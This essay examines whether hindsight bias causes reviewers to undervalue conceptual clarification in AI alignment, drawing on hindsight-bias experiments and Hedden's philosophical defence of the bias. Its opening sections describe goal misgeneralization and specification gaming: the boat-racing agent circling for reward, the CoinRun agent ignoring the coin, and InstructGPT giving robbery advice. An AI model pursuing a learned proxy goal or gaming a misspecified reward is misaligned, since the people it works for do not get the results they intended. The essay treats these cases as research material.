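# Hindsight obviousness and the review of conceptual work in AI alignment

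## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Conceptual work gives a field definitions, distinctions and better questions rather than measurements, methods or proofs. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, relies heavily on such work because its researchers still disagree about what words like "goal" and "optimization" should mean. Some of these researchers complain that reviewers give clarifications less credit than they deserve, because a good clarification looks obvious once understood and reviewers judge a paper only after reading it. Psychologists study a closely related effect called hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a result more predictable after learning it than one would have beforehand. The complaint is an empirical claim, and it could be true of some conceptual work and false of most.

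### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

An AI system can pursue the wrong goal because its designers specified the wrong one. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the best policy under the reward they had written was to go round in circles.

The designers can also specify the right goal and get a system that has learned a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct,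 but the agent had learned to go right, which earned the same points in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

The two failures are hard to confuse when described side by side, but Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) ran them together. In one paragraph, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The paragraph ends with a warning to be careful what we wish for, "because we might get it". That warning fits programmers who wrote down a bad goal. The "big mistake" could describe what they did, but it could equally describe what happened to programmers who wrote down a sensible goal and got paperclips anyway. In fairness, the paper recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit,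 clearly identified top goal. When somebody writes the goal into the machine, there is less room for it to learn another, so the distinction starts to matter once goals come from training.

Later technical work did not make this distinction either. A research agenda by Taylor and colleagues (2016) adopted two key obstacles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human values are hard to write down as an objective, and a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Neither describes the CoinRun failure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, divided safety problems into specification and robustness, according to whether the reward the agent sees matches the behaviour its designers want. Under that scheme, the coin agent's failure is a robustness problem, in the same category as agents that simply stop functioning in unfamiliar surroundings.

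*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment problem" and "inner alignment problem". The outer problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on, and the inner problem is to close the gap between that training objective and the one the trained system pursues. In the paper's toy example, every door in the training mazes is red. $O_{base}$ gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and $O_{alt}$ gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. The two are equal on every training maze, so success in training cannot show which one the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives reward reaching different objects.

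By 2025 the distinction had become background material. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains both failures in a short preliminary section and adds that they can occur together. But the distinction is still not clear to everyone. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), a retelling from a data-industry publisher, describes an AI "given a single goal". The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* notes that many people read the story that way, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it credits with first mentioning the example, has since said he meant the other failure. His later statement is weak evidence of whether anyone had clearly separated the two failures at the time.

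The idea is somewhat older than its names, though. Seven months before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI risk, expressed concern in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* about systems whose internal targets differ from the targets their builders trained them towards. The distinction can still be hard to apply. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, which failure this was depends on how the human raters would have scored a polite refusal. The raters' instructions put helpfulness first, and the model's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

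### Conceptual clarification and its neighbours

Conceptual clarification is work whose main product is a better definition, distinction, question or way of seeing a problem, rather than a new measurement, method or hard proof. Most papers contain some of it, and it isn't sharply separated from other kinds of work.

Exposition conveys what someone already understands to people who don't. James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism is hard to classify by this definition. By MIRI's account, Michael Faraday explored the subject guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and Maxwell, after reading him, invented the language that expressed it in three lines. On this compressed history, Maxwell's work counts as clarification, because Faraday could not formalize the intuition and other researchers could build on it accurately once Maxwell had.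 If Faraday already understood it all, the work would instead be brilliant exposition.

Relabelling gives a new name to something people already understood and removes no confusion. Langosco and colleagues did this openly and harmlessly when they dropped their own phrase "objective robustness failure" for another team's "goal misgeneralization". "Mesa-optimizer", the name Hubinger and colleagues gave to a trained system that itself runs an optimization process, is harder to classify. It could be seen as a change of vocabulary, since earlier discussions spoke of "optimization daemons", a framework Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace as potentially misleading and too suggestive of human-like agents. But they also defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition excludes, for example,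 a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything.

The same suspicion applies to goal misgeneralization, since machine learning researchers already knew that systems fail when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) accept that it is a special case of that problem and show why the special case deserves attention. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating.

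A term does more than rename something if it changes which repair to try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an example with an agent that plans using one model of how the world responds and another of what earns reward. Improving the first model normally helps, but if the second is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

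A paper's technical contribution is the part whose value lies in difficult proof, engineering or experiment. The paper on logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements, makes a substantial one. In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares said he was excited that MIRI's researchers could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to such statements, which they could not do a few years earlier, rather than by any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. A reviewer who graded only the theorems would not be assessing this reduction in confusion.

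### Deconfusion

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called this loss of confusion "deconfusion". The post appeared under his name, though several staff wrote parts of it. In the post, the term means reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of wondering, at ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he had lost this confusion because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked hard to develop, though he was no better a mathematician than those of 1700. So people can pass deconfusion on to others, who need much less work to learn the concepts than it took to develop them.

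In a footnote, Soares complains that AI has no venue where a researcher can report having been confused about X and now being able to say Y. He suspects there are many reasons, and the one he names is that Y "usually sounds obviously true once stated", which makes it hard to present as an impressive practical result. This may be one reason researchers have trouble getting credit for conceptual work.

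This is testimony from an author with a stake in the matter, who cites no review or rejection as evidence. The same footnote also suggests another explanation. Soares apologizes that every paper he wrote for academic publication does a poor job of saying what he had been confused about. A reviewer who never learns what the confusion was cannot credit the paper with removing it, whether or not hindsight makes the result look obvious. Elsewhere MIRI concedes that, for now, one must discern the deconfusion in its results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations, which might also make a careful reviewer hesitate.

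### How peer review works

In peer review, researchers vet each other's papers before publication. An editor or a committee sends a submission to a few people who know the area, often three. Each writes a report and recommends acceptance or rejection, and at many venues each also gives a numerical score. They assess correctness (whether the arguments and data are sound), novelty (whether people already knew this), significance (whether it matters) and usually clarity.

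Journals take submissions all year, and an editor can send a paper back for revision several times. A conference has a submission deadline, after which a programme committee of researchers compares hundreds or thousands of papers at once and makes its selection within a few months, typically giving authors one short chance to reply. In computer science, the leading conferences carry at least as much prestige as journals, so a good deal of alignment work goes through conference review. An author whose reviewer writes "this is obvious" has less opportunity there to explain what people believed before the paper.

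Some reviews assess difficulty as a separate criterion. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, commissioned outside reviews of MIRI papers. According to an email that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, it wanted the reviews to assess how reasonable the argument was and how novel, significant and hard to get the results were. A clarification that now looks easy will almost by definition do badly on difficulty, and may do badly on novelty too.

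### The four-step claim

Spelled out, the complaint is an argument with four steps:

1. Clarifications feel obvious once understood.
2. The feeling overstates how obvious they were.
3. Reviewers mark work down for it.
4. Such work therefore gets less credit than it deserves.

Step 1 concerns hindsight obviousness, the sense, after understanding an idea, that anyone could easily have had it. A group of theoretical computer scientists described this impression in their field in a *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* (2008). Yudkowsky predicted it for future work in a 2016 email that Soares reprinted. He wrote that techniques usable in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that any reviewer who has not struggled with the problem for years will think "I could have thought of that". Both statements come from people defending conceptual work, and neither can show how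 common the impression is. Better evidence would come from asking many readers how easily someone could have thought of a given clarification, after checking that they understood it, and asking the same about theorems and experiments. If readers found clarifications no more obvious than theorems and experiments, the step would fail as a claim about clarifications in particular.

Step 2 requires the impression of obviousness to be wrong, and sometimes it will be right. Testing it takes a foresight judgement, which people make, and ideally record, before they see the idea. One way is to give comparable researchers the problem without the solution and count how many find the distinction. If most do, the reviewer who called it obvious was correct. The result will depend on which researchers are asked. In 2018, a MIRI researcher could have said with some justification that the inner alignment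 problem was familiar, while Langosco and colleagues could still write in a 2022 paper that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization.

Step 3 links the reviewer's feeling that a paper is obvious to a lower score. But a reviewer may call a paper obvious and reject it for vague definitions or missing experiments, or may find an idea obvious in retrospect and admire it for that. The cleanest support would be an experiment in which reviewers score the same contribution in two versions, one of which first makes them commit to an answer of their own. Higher scores in that version would suggest that hindsight had been lowering the paper's score. Weaker evidence would be a set of real reviews in which "obvious" goes with low scores among papers of similar quality. If neither showed a difference in scores, steps 1 and 2 could still be true but do no harm.

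### Less credit than what?

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. A reviewer can mark a paper down for a bad reason and still arrive at the right mark, for instance by also overrating its importance. Being easy to understand may help a clarification as well as hurt it, because people remember it, repeat it and build on it. MIRI itself argues that worries about AI risk spread among machine-learning scientists only after their proponents had made the concepts coherent.

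Undervaluing is a comparison, and it needs a standard of what the work was worth. Write $C$ for the credit a paper receives and $W$ for its worth. The claim is then that, on average,

$$E[C \mid W=w,\ \text{conceptual}] < E[C \mid W=w,\ \text{other}]$$

for papers of the same worth $w$. Suppose a conference accepted 15% of its conceptual submissions and 25% of the others. Those invented figures would fit reviewers who undervalue clarifications. They would fit just as well a pile of submissions in which relabelling is common and real clarification rare, because nobody has held $W$ fixed.

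Holding the value of the work fixed is difficult. Citations are the obvious measure, but acceptance at a well-known venue brings citations, so they partly reflect the credit they are supposed to check. Asking experts years later introduces the opposite hindsight problem, since a successful idea can look more valuable than anyone had reason to think when it was new. Failed clarifications are mostly forgotten, so the remaining sample is skewed toward successes. A fair test would start from all the submissions, including rejected ones, and track what later researchers managed to do with each.

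The claim also depends on how reviewers treat other kinds of work. Experimenters, too, hear that their results were to be expected, and if reviewers discount all papers equally, hindsight bias puts conceptual work at no particular disadvantage. Reviewers might discount conceptual work more because readers can see the difficulty of a long proof or an expensive experiment on the page, while a distinction that took years to work out can fit in a sentence. Someone would still have to measure whether this has an effect and how large it is.

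The distinction between inner and outer alignment cannot settle the matter, because it was successful. Researchers now teach it as background, and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 included a formal definition and experiments in which trained agents ran past coins. We don't know how the reviewers would have scored the distinction without these additions.

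## How learning a research result changes judgements of its predictability

Psychologists have tested steps much like 1 and 2 since the 1970s, using battles, therapy cases and laboratory results instead of clarifications. They use two main designs. In one, some people judge how likely an outcome was without knowing what happened, and others make the same judgement after hearing what happened. In the other, people record an estimate beforehand and later try to remember it. The second design takes longer because the researchers have to wait for the event, but it lets them compare each person's later answer with that person's own earlier estimate.

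### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, used the first design on students at two Israeli universities. Each student read about 150 words on an event that Fischhoff expected to be unfamiliar. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, who had only 12,000 men but fought on ground that suited them. The students assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that stated a different outcome as fact, so three of the four received a false report.

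Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the average probability of an outcome was higher among students told that it had happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome gave it 100%, so most still thought things could have gone differently.

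The reports roughly doubled the odds that students gave to an outcome, and the multiplier was larger for outcomes that the uninformed students had thought improbable. If the same happened with ideas, hindsight would exaggerate the obviousness of the most original ones the most. But part of this pattern may be an artefact of the calculation, because the multiplier is the odds given with the report divided by the odds given without it, and is larger when the odds without it are low by chance.

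Reports also changed how relevant facts seemed. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 with no report, 5.8 after a report of a British victory and 4.1 after a report of a Gurka victory.

None of this is clearly a mistake, because Fischhoff had let the students use the report. In a second experiment, he gave 80 students a report and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the uninformed students had. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. In 14 of 16 comparisons, students who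 had a report guessed higher probabilities for the reported outcome than students who had none. The average difference was 8.7 points. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to a reviewer's, since a reviewer who calls a paper obvious is guessing what other people could have seen without it.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the recall design in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

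Fischhoff favours the explanation that as soon as people hear an outcome, they combine it with everything else they know about the event, so they cannot easily return to their earlier state of mind. He also suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where somebody starting from the entrance would have got lost. The comparison fits conceptual papers rather well, since they usually present the route that worked.

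### Results of scientific studies

People have long complained that social science findings look obvious afterwards. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, an essay on Read the Sequences, quotes a magazine editor who said that social scientists discover that people's behaviour is "pretty much what you'd expect", and replies that this expectation is all hindsight. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) tested this explanation in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. They accepted that scientists have little standing to correct a member of the public who thinks a problem wasn't worth the money. But if the same person says the study was unnecessary because its results were predictable, experimenters can check whether people could have predicted them.

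In three experiments by Slovic and Fischhoff, people tended to believe that they had known all along what a study would find. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew a result to explain how the study could have come out the opposite way, this bias shrank but did not disappear. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who learned the results of certain studies found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than people who considered the same results as hypothetical. All the participants had first read how the studies worked.

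The hypothetical question makes this a stricter test than Fischhoff's first experiment. Somebody who supposes that a study found X, and then judges how likely a repeat is to find X again, has nearly the same information as somebody who reads that it did find X, so their answers should nearly match. Somebody who reads the result also learns that it was thought worth reporting, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the difference.

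Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.40, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a randomly picked person who knows the result will rate it as more predictable than a randomly picked person who doesn't about 61 times in 100. The effect in this experiment is therefore modest, and many readers who know a result will rate it as less predictable than a reader who doesn't. Chen and colleagues also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked people to ignore what they knew, with 890 participants and found a larger average effect of d = 0.60.

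That second result has not always replicated. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil in a preregistered study and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. One of these figures may be a misprint, because an interval for d is normally close to symmetrical around the estimate and this one isn't. If the lower bound should be −0.07, the interval includes zero. Either way, its upper bound is well below 0.60.

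FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an online atlas of replications, lists Pinto (2024) as another failure to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper. But its title and stated result closely match those of Seda and colleagues. The two entries may describe the same data, so it would be unwise to count them as two failures. Both also concern Fischhoff's passages rather than scientific results. The main evidence on scientific results is still the 1977 paper and one successful replication.

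Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias about scientific results in two experiments, the first with 112 online workers and the second with 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, including one on whether early exposure to television delays language. Some read only what the researchers had done, some also read the result, and some read the result with an explanation. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the result expected to be more surprised by it than people who had seen it. This held for all four studies, but only one of the differences was clearly significant. The second experiment did not show this pattern.

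This has at least two possible explanations. Participants had to explain how the study could have come out differently before they rated it, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. They couldn't check because every group did the exercise. The experiments were also small. With about 37 people per group in the first one, a comparison of two groups on a single study would miss a true effect of 0.40 more than half the time.

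Fischhoff (2025) writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that researchers have since found the bias in many kinds of study, inside and outside the laboratory. He lists patent evaluation among the practical problems where other disciplines have implicated it. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so a warning in the reviewer instructions would probably achieve nothing. He thinks helping people reconstruct their past perspective might work, which fits the reduction in bias that he and Slovic found in 1977.

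Most of these participants were students or online workers, whereas reviewers are specialists. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) cite a 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham which found that the bias is smaller among people with more experience of the task. Experienced reviewers may therefore shift their judgements less than the students did. But it is unclear whether reading papers counts as experience of this task, because a researcher may have read hundreds in a field without ever having to estimate, before reading one, how likely its main idea was.

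### When an obvious finding also looks important

Step 3 requires that reviewers mark work down because it seems obvious. The best-known experiments on hindsight don't test this, since their participants estimated probabilities or rated surprise and did not grade anything. Masnick and Zimmerman (2007), in *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, came closer. They asked 94 undergraduates whether direct instruction or discovery learning was the more effective way to teach. The students then read the same one-page description of a study comparing the two and rated the study's methods. Next they read a result favouring one side, with or without an explanation. They rated how obvious, important and interesting the conclusions were, and rated the methods again.

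The result seemed more obvious to students whose belief it confirmed than to students whose belief it contradicted. The first group also raised their ratings of the methods and the second group lowered theirs, although the methods had not changed. The later journal version, *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* (Masnick and Zimmerman, 2009), reports that the first group also rated the findings as more important and more interesting. If reviewers behave like these students, a paper that seems obvious to them may get a better score.

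This is evidence against step 3 as a general rule, but it doesn't refute it. Agreement with the reader's belief raised both ratings. Among readers who agree with a finding equally, those who think it more obvious could still think it less important, and comparing group averages wouldn't reveal this. The students also had no reason to ask whether the finding was new enough to publish, and reviewers are most likely to hold obviousness against a paper when they ask that question.

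The 2007 and 2009 versions of the work, which appear to describe the same 94 people, also disagree about the role of explanations. In the 2009 abstract, findings that confirmed readers' beliefs looked more obvious with or without an explanation. In 2007, Masnick and Zimmerman wrote that belief made little difference to obviousness without an explanation, and that adding one made confirmed results look more obvious and contradicted results less so. In an earlier experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, Wong (1995) gave readers the results of 12 studies of teaching methods, sometimes the real result and sometimes its opposite, and found that explanations made results look more obvious. A conceptual paper consists largely of explanation, so its claims could be especially likely to look obvious. The 2007 pattern suggests that this would happen mainly among readers who already agree with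 the paper.

Hom and Van Nuland (2019), in *Evaluating scientific research*, asked students whether they thought a behaviour in an animal experiment was learned or genetic, then told about half of them, chosen at random, that it was genetic. Only the students who had expected a genetic result showed hindsight bias, coming to think that they had known it all along. Those who had expected the behaviour to be learned judged the experiment less ethical and less scientifically sound.

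A reader of a new distinction is hard to place in either group. Before 2019 few people had an opinion on whether inner and outer alignment were different problems, so most readers had no belief to confirm. If a clarification shows reviewers that their thinking was confused, they might react with the hostility that Hom and Van Nuland found, and would then be more likely to call the clarification wrong than obvious.

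### Researchers judging their own results

Preregistration is the closest thing in ordinary science to a recorded foresight judgement. Its advocates recommend it partly because a written plan should stop researchers from thinking afterwards that they had expected whatever they found. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people presenting posters at scientific conferences. According to Mark Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, 351 presenters reported how expected their results had been, and the correlation between these reports and whether they had preregistered was r = −.01.

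If preregistration protected people from hindsight bias, presenters who had preregistered should have described their results as less expected, giving a negative correlation. Among the 351 presenters, the correlation was −.01 (95% interval about −.11 to .09), so preregistration had almost no linear relationship with how expected they said their results were. The interval allows for a weak association in either direction but not a strong one.

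It doesn't show why. Perhaps neither group had any hindsight bias. Perhaps both had it to the same degree, because a preregistration normally records a hypothesis and a method rather than a probability, so people can still exaggerate how confident they were in the hypothesis they wrote down. Or preregistration may have reduced the bias while something else hid the effect. The presenters chose for themselves whether to preregister, and researchers who already have a firm expectation may be more inclined to do so. They would then report higher expectedness because they had in fact expected their results more strongly.

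To tell these apart, somebody would need to record the presenters' probabilities before the results came in and compare them with the ones the presenters later remembered, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with predictions about Nixon's trips. Rubin quotes a broader conclusion by Blank and colleagues, that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They say they based it partly on rereading the earlier literature, and the correlation alone couldn't support it. The study also asked people about their own work, whereas a reviewer judges somebody else's and has less reason to want it to have been predictable.

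### When a shift in hindsight is reasonable

The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes the assumption, implicit so far in the use of "bias", that a judgement should not change once the result is known. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, he considers a juror who must estimate how likely a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway, given what the company knew at the time. The juror will give a higher estimate after learning that a train did derail, and Hedden argues that this is often rational.

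Let A be somebody who doesn't yet know whether a hypothesis H is true, and let $ES_A(H)$ be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which A's evidence supports H. On Hedden's first definition, a judge with degrees of belief P shows hindsight bias if

$$P(ES_A(H) > t \mid H) > P(ES_A(H) > t)$$

where $t$ is some threshold for strong support. In words, the judge is more confident that A had strong evidence for H on the assumption that H is true. His second definition replaces the threshold with an average, so that what rises is the expected degree of support:

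$$\sum_n P(ES_A(H)=n \mid H)\,n > \sum_n P(ES_A(H)=n)\,n$$

He gives two reasons why either inequality can hold for a rational judge. The first is that the judge rarely knows everything A knew. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that no briefing document contains. Evidence points towards truths more often than falsehoods, so the derailment makes it more likely that the employee's unseen evidence pointed to danger.

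The second reason applies even when the judge has the same evidence as A, because the judge may be unsure what it shows. Hedden imagines somebody analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst thinks each version is equally likely to be right, so starts with a probability of 0.5 that an exposed person will get the cancer. If an exposed person then turns out to have it, the analyst should become almost certain that 0.999 was the right answer, and so that the data had supported the diagnosis all along.

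One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the data showed and have nothing to learn from the outcome. Hedden doubts this because even a perfect reasoner can have reason to suspect an error in her own work. He adds that if the only thing wrong with hindsight bias is that people aren't perfect reasoners, it is much less embarrassing than psychologists have supposed. He says his defence is only partial, since people can shift their judgements further than the evidence warrants, or shift them because it flatters them.

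Fischhoff had conceded part of this in 1975. A judge who knew of four struggles just like the British one, two of which the Gurkas had won, could reasonably raise the Gurkas' chances on hearing of another Gurka victory, from 2 in 4 to 3 in 5 by simple counting. He doubted that this sort of learning explained his results, but more recent work suggests that learning does play some part. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (2025), Kreis, Hermann and colleagues set out to replicate an experiment by Groß and colleagues. In the original experiment, people showed hindsight bias about objects they had judged even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. Kreis and colleagues describe this bias as occurring together with better estimates for new objects.

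### Splitting a reviewer's shift in two

An invented example shows how large a shift Hedden's argument can justify. A reviewer reads a paper that establishes a hypothesis, H, and wants to know how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. Before seeing the result, she would have given equal weight to two readings of that evidence, one on which it made H 80% likely and another on which it made H 30% likely. Her expected figure would have been 55%.

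H was more likely to turn out true if the first reading was correct, so learning H should make her favour that reading:

$$P(\text{80\% reading} \mid H) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

Her new expected figure is $0.73 \times 80\% + 0.27 \times 30\%$, or about 66%, so a shift of 11 points is warranted. If she says after reading the paper that the evidence had pointed to H at 80%, she has moved 25 points, which is 14 more than is warranted.

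The same calculation works for any number of readings. If $m$ is the expected support before she learns the result and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of her beliefs about it, the warranted shift is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

provided that she would believe H to exactly the degree that the correct reading supports it. In the example, $m$ is 0.55 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, which gives 0.11. A reviewer who had no doubt about what the earlier evidence showed would have $\sigma = 0$ and no justification for shifting at all. This offers a second explanation of why experienced people shift less. They may be less biased, or they may simply have been less unsure.

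The formula could justify the students' shift in Fischhoff's first experiment. Students divided 100% among four outcomes, so the average starting probability was 25%. A shift of 10.8 points would be fully warranted if a typical student was unsure how strongly the passage supported an outcome, by about 16 points either way. That much uncertainty doesn't seem excessive for a student who had read 150 words about an unfamiliar war.

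In the second and third experiments, the students tried to reproduce judgements made without the outcome and got them wrong in a consistent direction. This looks like better evidence of error, but a sensible student who trusted the report would also have shifted towards it and missed. Hedden's reasoning depends on outcomes being connected to the evidence, whereas Fischhoff assigned the reported outcomes at random, so most of them were false. Even the true outcomes had little support in the passages. Students without a report had given them probabilities of 34%, 11%, 34% and 27%, an average barely above the 25% for a blind guess among four.

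The Nixon study doesn't have this problem, since the events were real. Somebody who has forgotten an estimate may reasonably use the outcome to guess what it was, but reasonable guesses shouldn't be too high on average for the events that happened. The participants' guesses were too high, which would be reasonable only if they could be excused for overrating their own forecasting skill. The results from Slovic and Fischhoff's hypothetical questions are even harder to explain as reasonable inference, because both groups had nearly the same information. Together, these studies make it likely that ordinary hindsight shifts are at least partly excessive, but none of them measures how large the excess would be for a reviewer.

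The split also matters for attempts to correct the bias. Hedden warns that techniques such as asking people to consider the opposite outcome may make their judgements worse. In the example, an exercise that lowers the reviewer's estimate from 80% to 66% helps her, but one that lowers it back to 55% also undoes the part of the increase that was justified.

### Was it well supported, or was it easy to think of?

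A reviewer who calls a clarification obvious usually means that anyone could have thought of it, not that the evidence supported it. Hedden extends his argument from evidence to how strongly A or an average person would have believed H at the time, reasoning that people's beliefs roughly follow their evidence. But a person needs to have H in mind before believing it to any degree. Hedden's argument works because evidence tends to favour what is true, and true or useful ideas have no similar tendency to come to mind easily. Learning that a distinction is sound is therefore only weak evidence about how hard it was to find.

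The experiments have the same limitation, because none of them required participants to come up with the answer. Fischhoff's students chose among four printed outcomes, and Masnick and Zimmerman's chose between two teaching methods. Slovic and Fischhoff described the possible results to the people who didn't know the real one. When the result is a clarification, coming up with it may be most of the work. If asked in 2015 whether a system trained on the right goal could end up pursuing a different one, many machine-learning researchers might have said yes even though they had never raised the question themselves.

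A reviewer can still learn something about difficulty from the finished idea. It may be short and built from familiar parts, and somebody did find it, so it can't have been out of reach. What she should conclude depends heavily on how many people had been looking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an easy idea is one that a researcher has a 20% chance of finding in a year's work on the problem, and a hard idea is one with a 1% chance. The reviewer starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the idea turned up after ten fruitless researcher-years, the probability that it was easy rises to

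$$\frac{0.8^{10} \times 0.2}{0.8^{10} \times 0.2 + 0.99^{10} \times 0.01} \approx 0.70$$

If it turned up after thirty fruitless researcher-years, the same formula gives 0.03. The paper could be identical in both cases, but a reviewer who says "anyone could have thought of that" would probably be right in the first and almost certainly wrong in the second.

She would seldom know which case she was in. With theorems and prizes, somebody had already stated the problem, so there is often a record of failed attempts. A clarification may pose a new question as well as answer it. If nobody had been working on that question, the lack of an earlier answer is very weak evidence that it was hard.

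## How seeing a solution changes judgements of its difficulty

A conceptual clarification, such as the distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between inner and outer alignment, is more like the solution to a puzzle than the outcome of an event. Someone who knows the result of a war, a state visit or an experiment can ask how likely it was. A clarification has no outcome to assess in this way. It gives readers an answer along with much of the question, and to judge its difficulty they have to guess how many people could have produced it without help.

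In *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group whether a municipality should take precautions against a river flood, and another group, told that a flood had happened, whether it should have taken them. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions, while most of the second thought the municipality negligent for not taking them. By Hedden's argument, some of that difference may be reasonable, because the flood is evidence of how likely the river was to flood. Seeing an answer, however, is much weaker evidence of how many people missed it.

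### Anagrams and tapped tunes

In 1996, the psychologists Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby asked participants to judge how hard anagrams would be for other people. Participants who saw the solution next to the anagram could not go by their own effort, and their judgements matched the real difficulty less closely than those of participants who had to solve it first. Participants who had recently read the solution in a list of words made a different error. They solved the anagram more easily and took it to be easier for others as well.

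A reviewer who first meets an idea in a submission is like the people who saw the solution next to the anagram, because she can't judge the problem's difficulty from her own attempt to solve it. If she has already heard the idea in talks and blog posts, she is more like the people who had read the list. She may then find the argument easy to follow and attribute this to the idea itself rather than to having heard it before.

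Psychologists call the general difficulty of setting aside what one knows the curse of knowledge. Gregory Mandel (2016), in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, describes a well-known demonstration in which people tapped out the rhythms of familiar tunes for a listener. The tappers predicted that listeners would name the tune 50% of the time, but listeners did so only 3% of the time. Presumably the tappers overestimated because they could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps.

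This result applies to authors at least as well as to reviewers. Tappers overestimate how much their taps convey, and an author who remembers being confused may likewise overestimate how much of that confusion a paper conveys. Soares has admitted that MIRI's papers did a poor job of explaining the confusions they started from, which fits this pattern.

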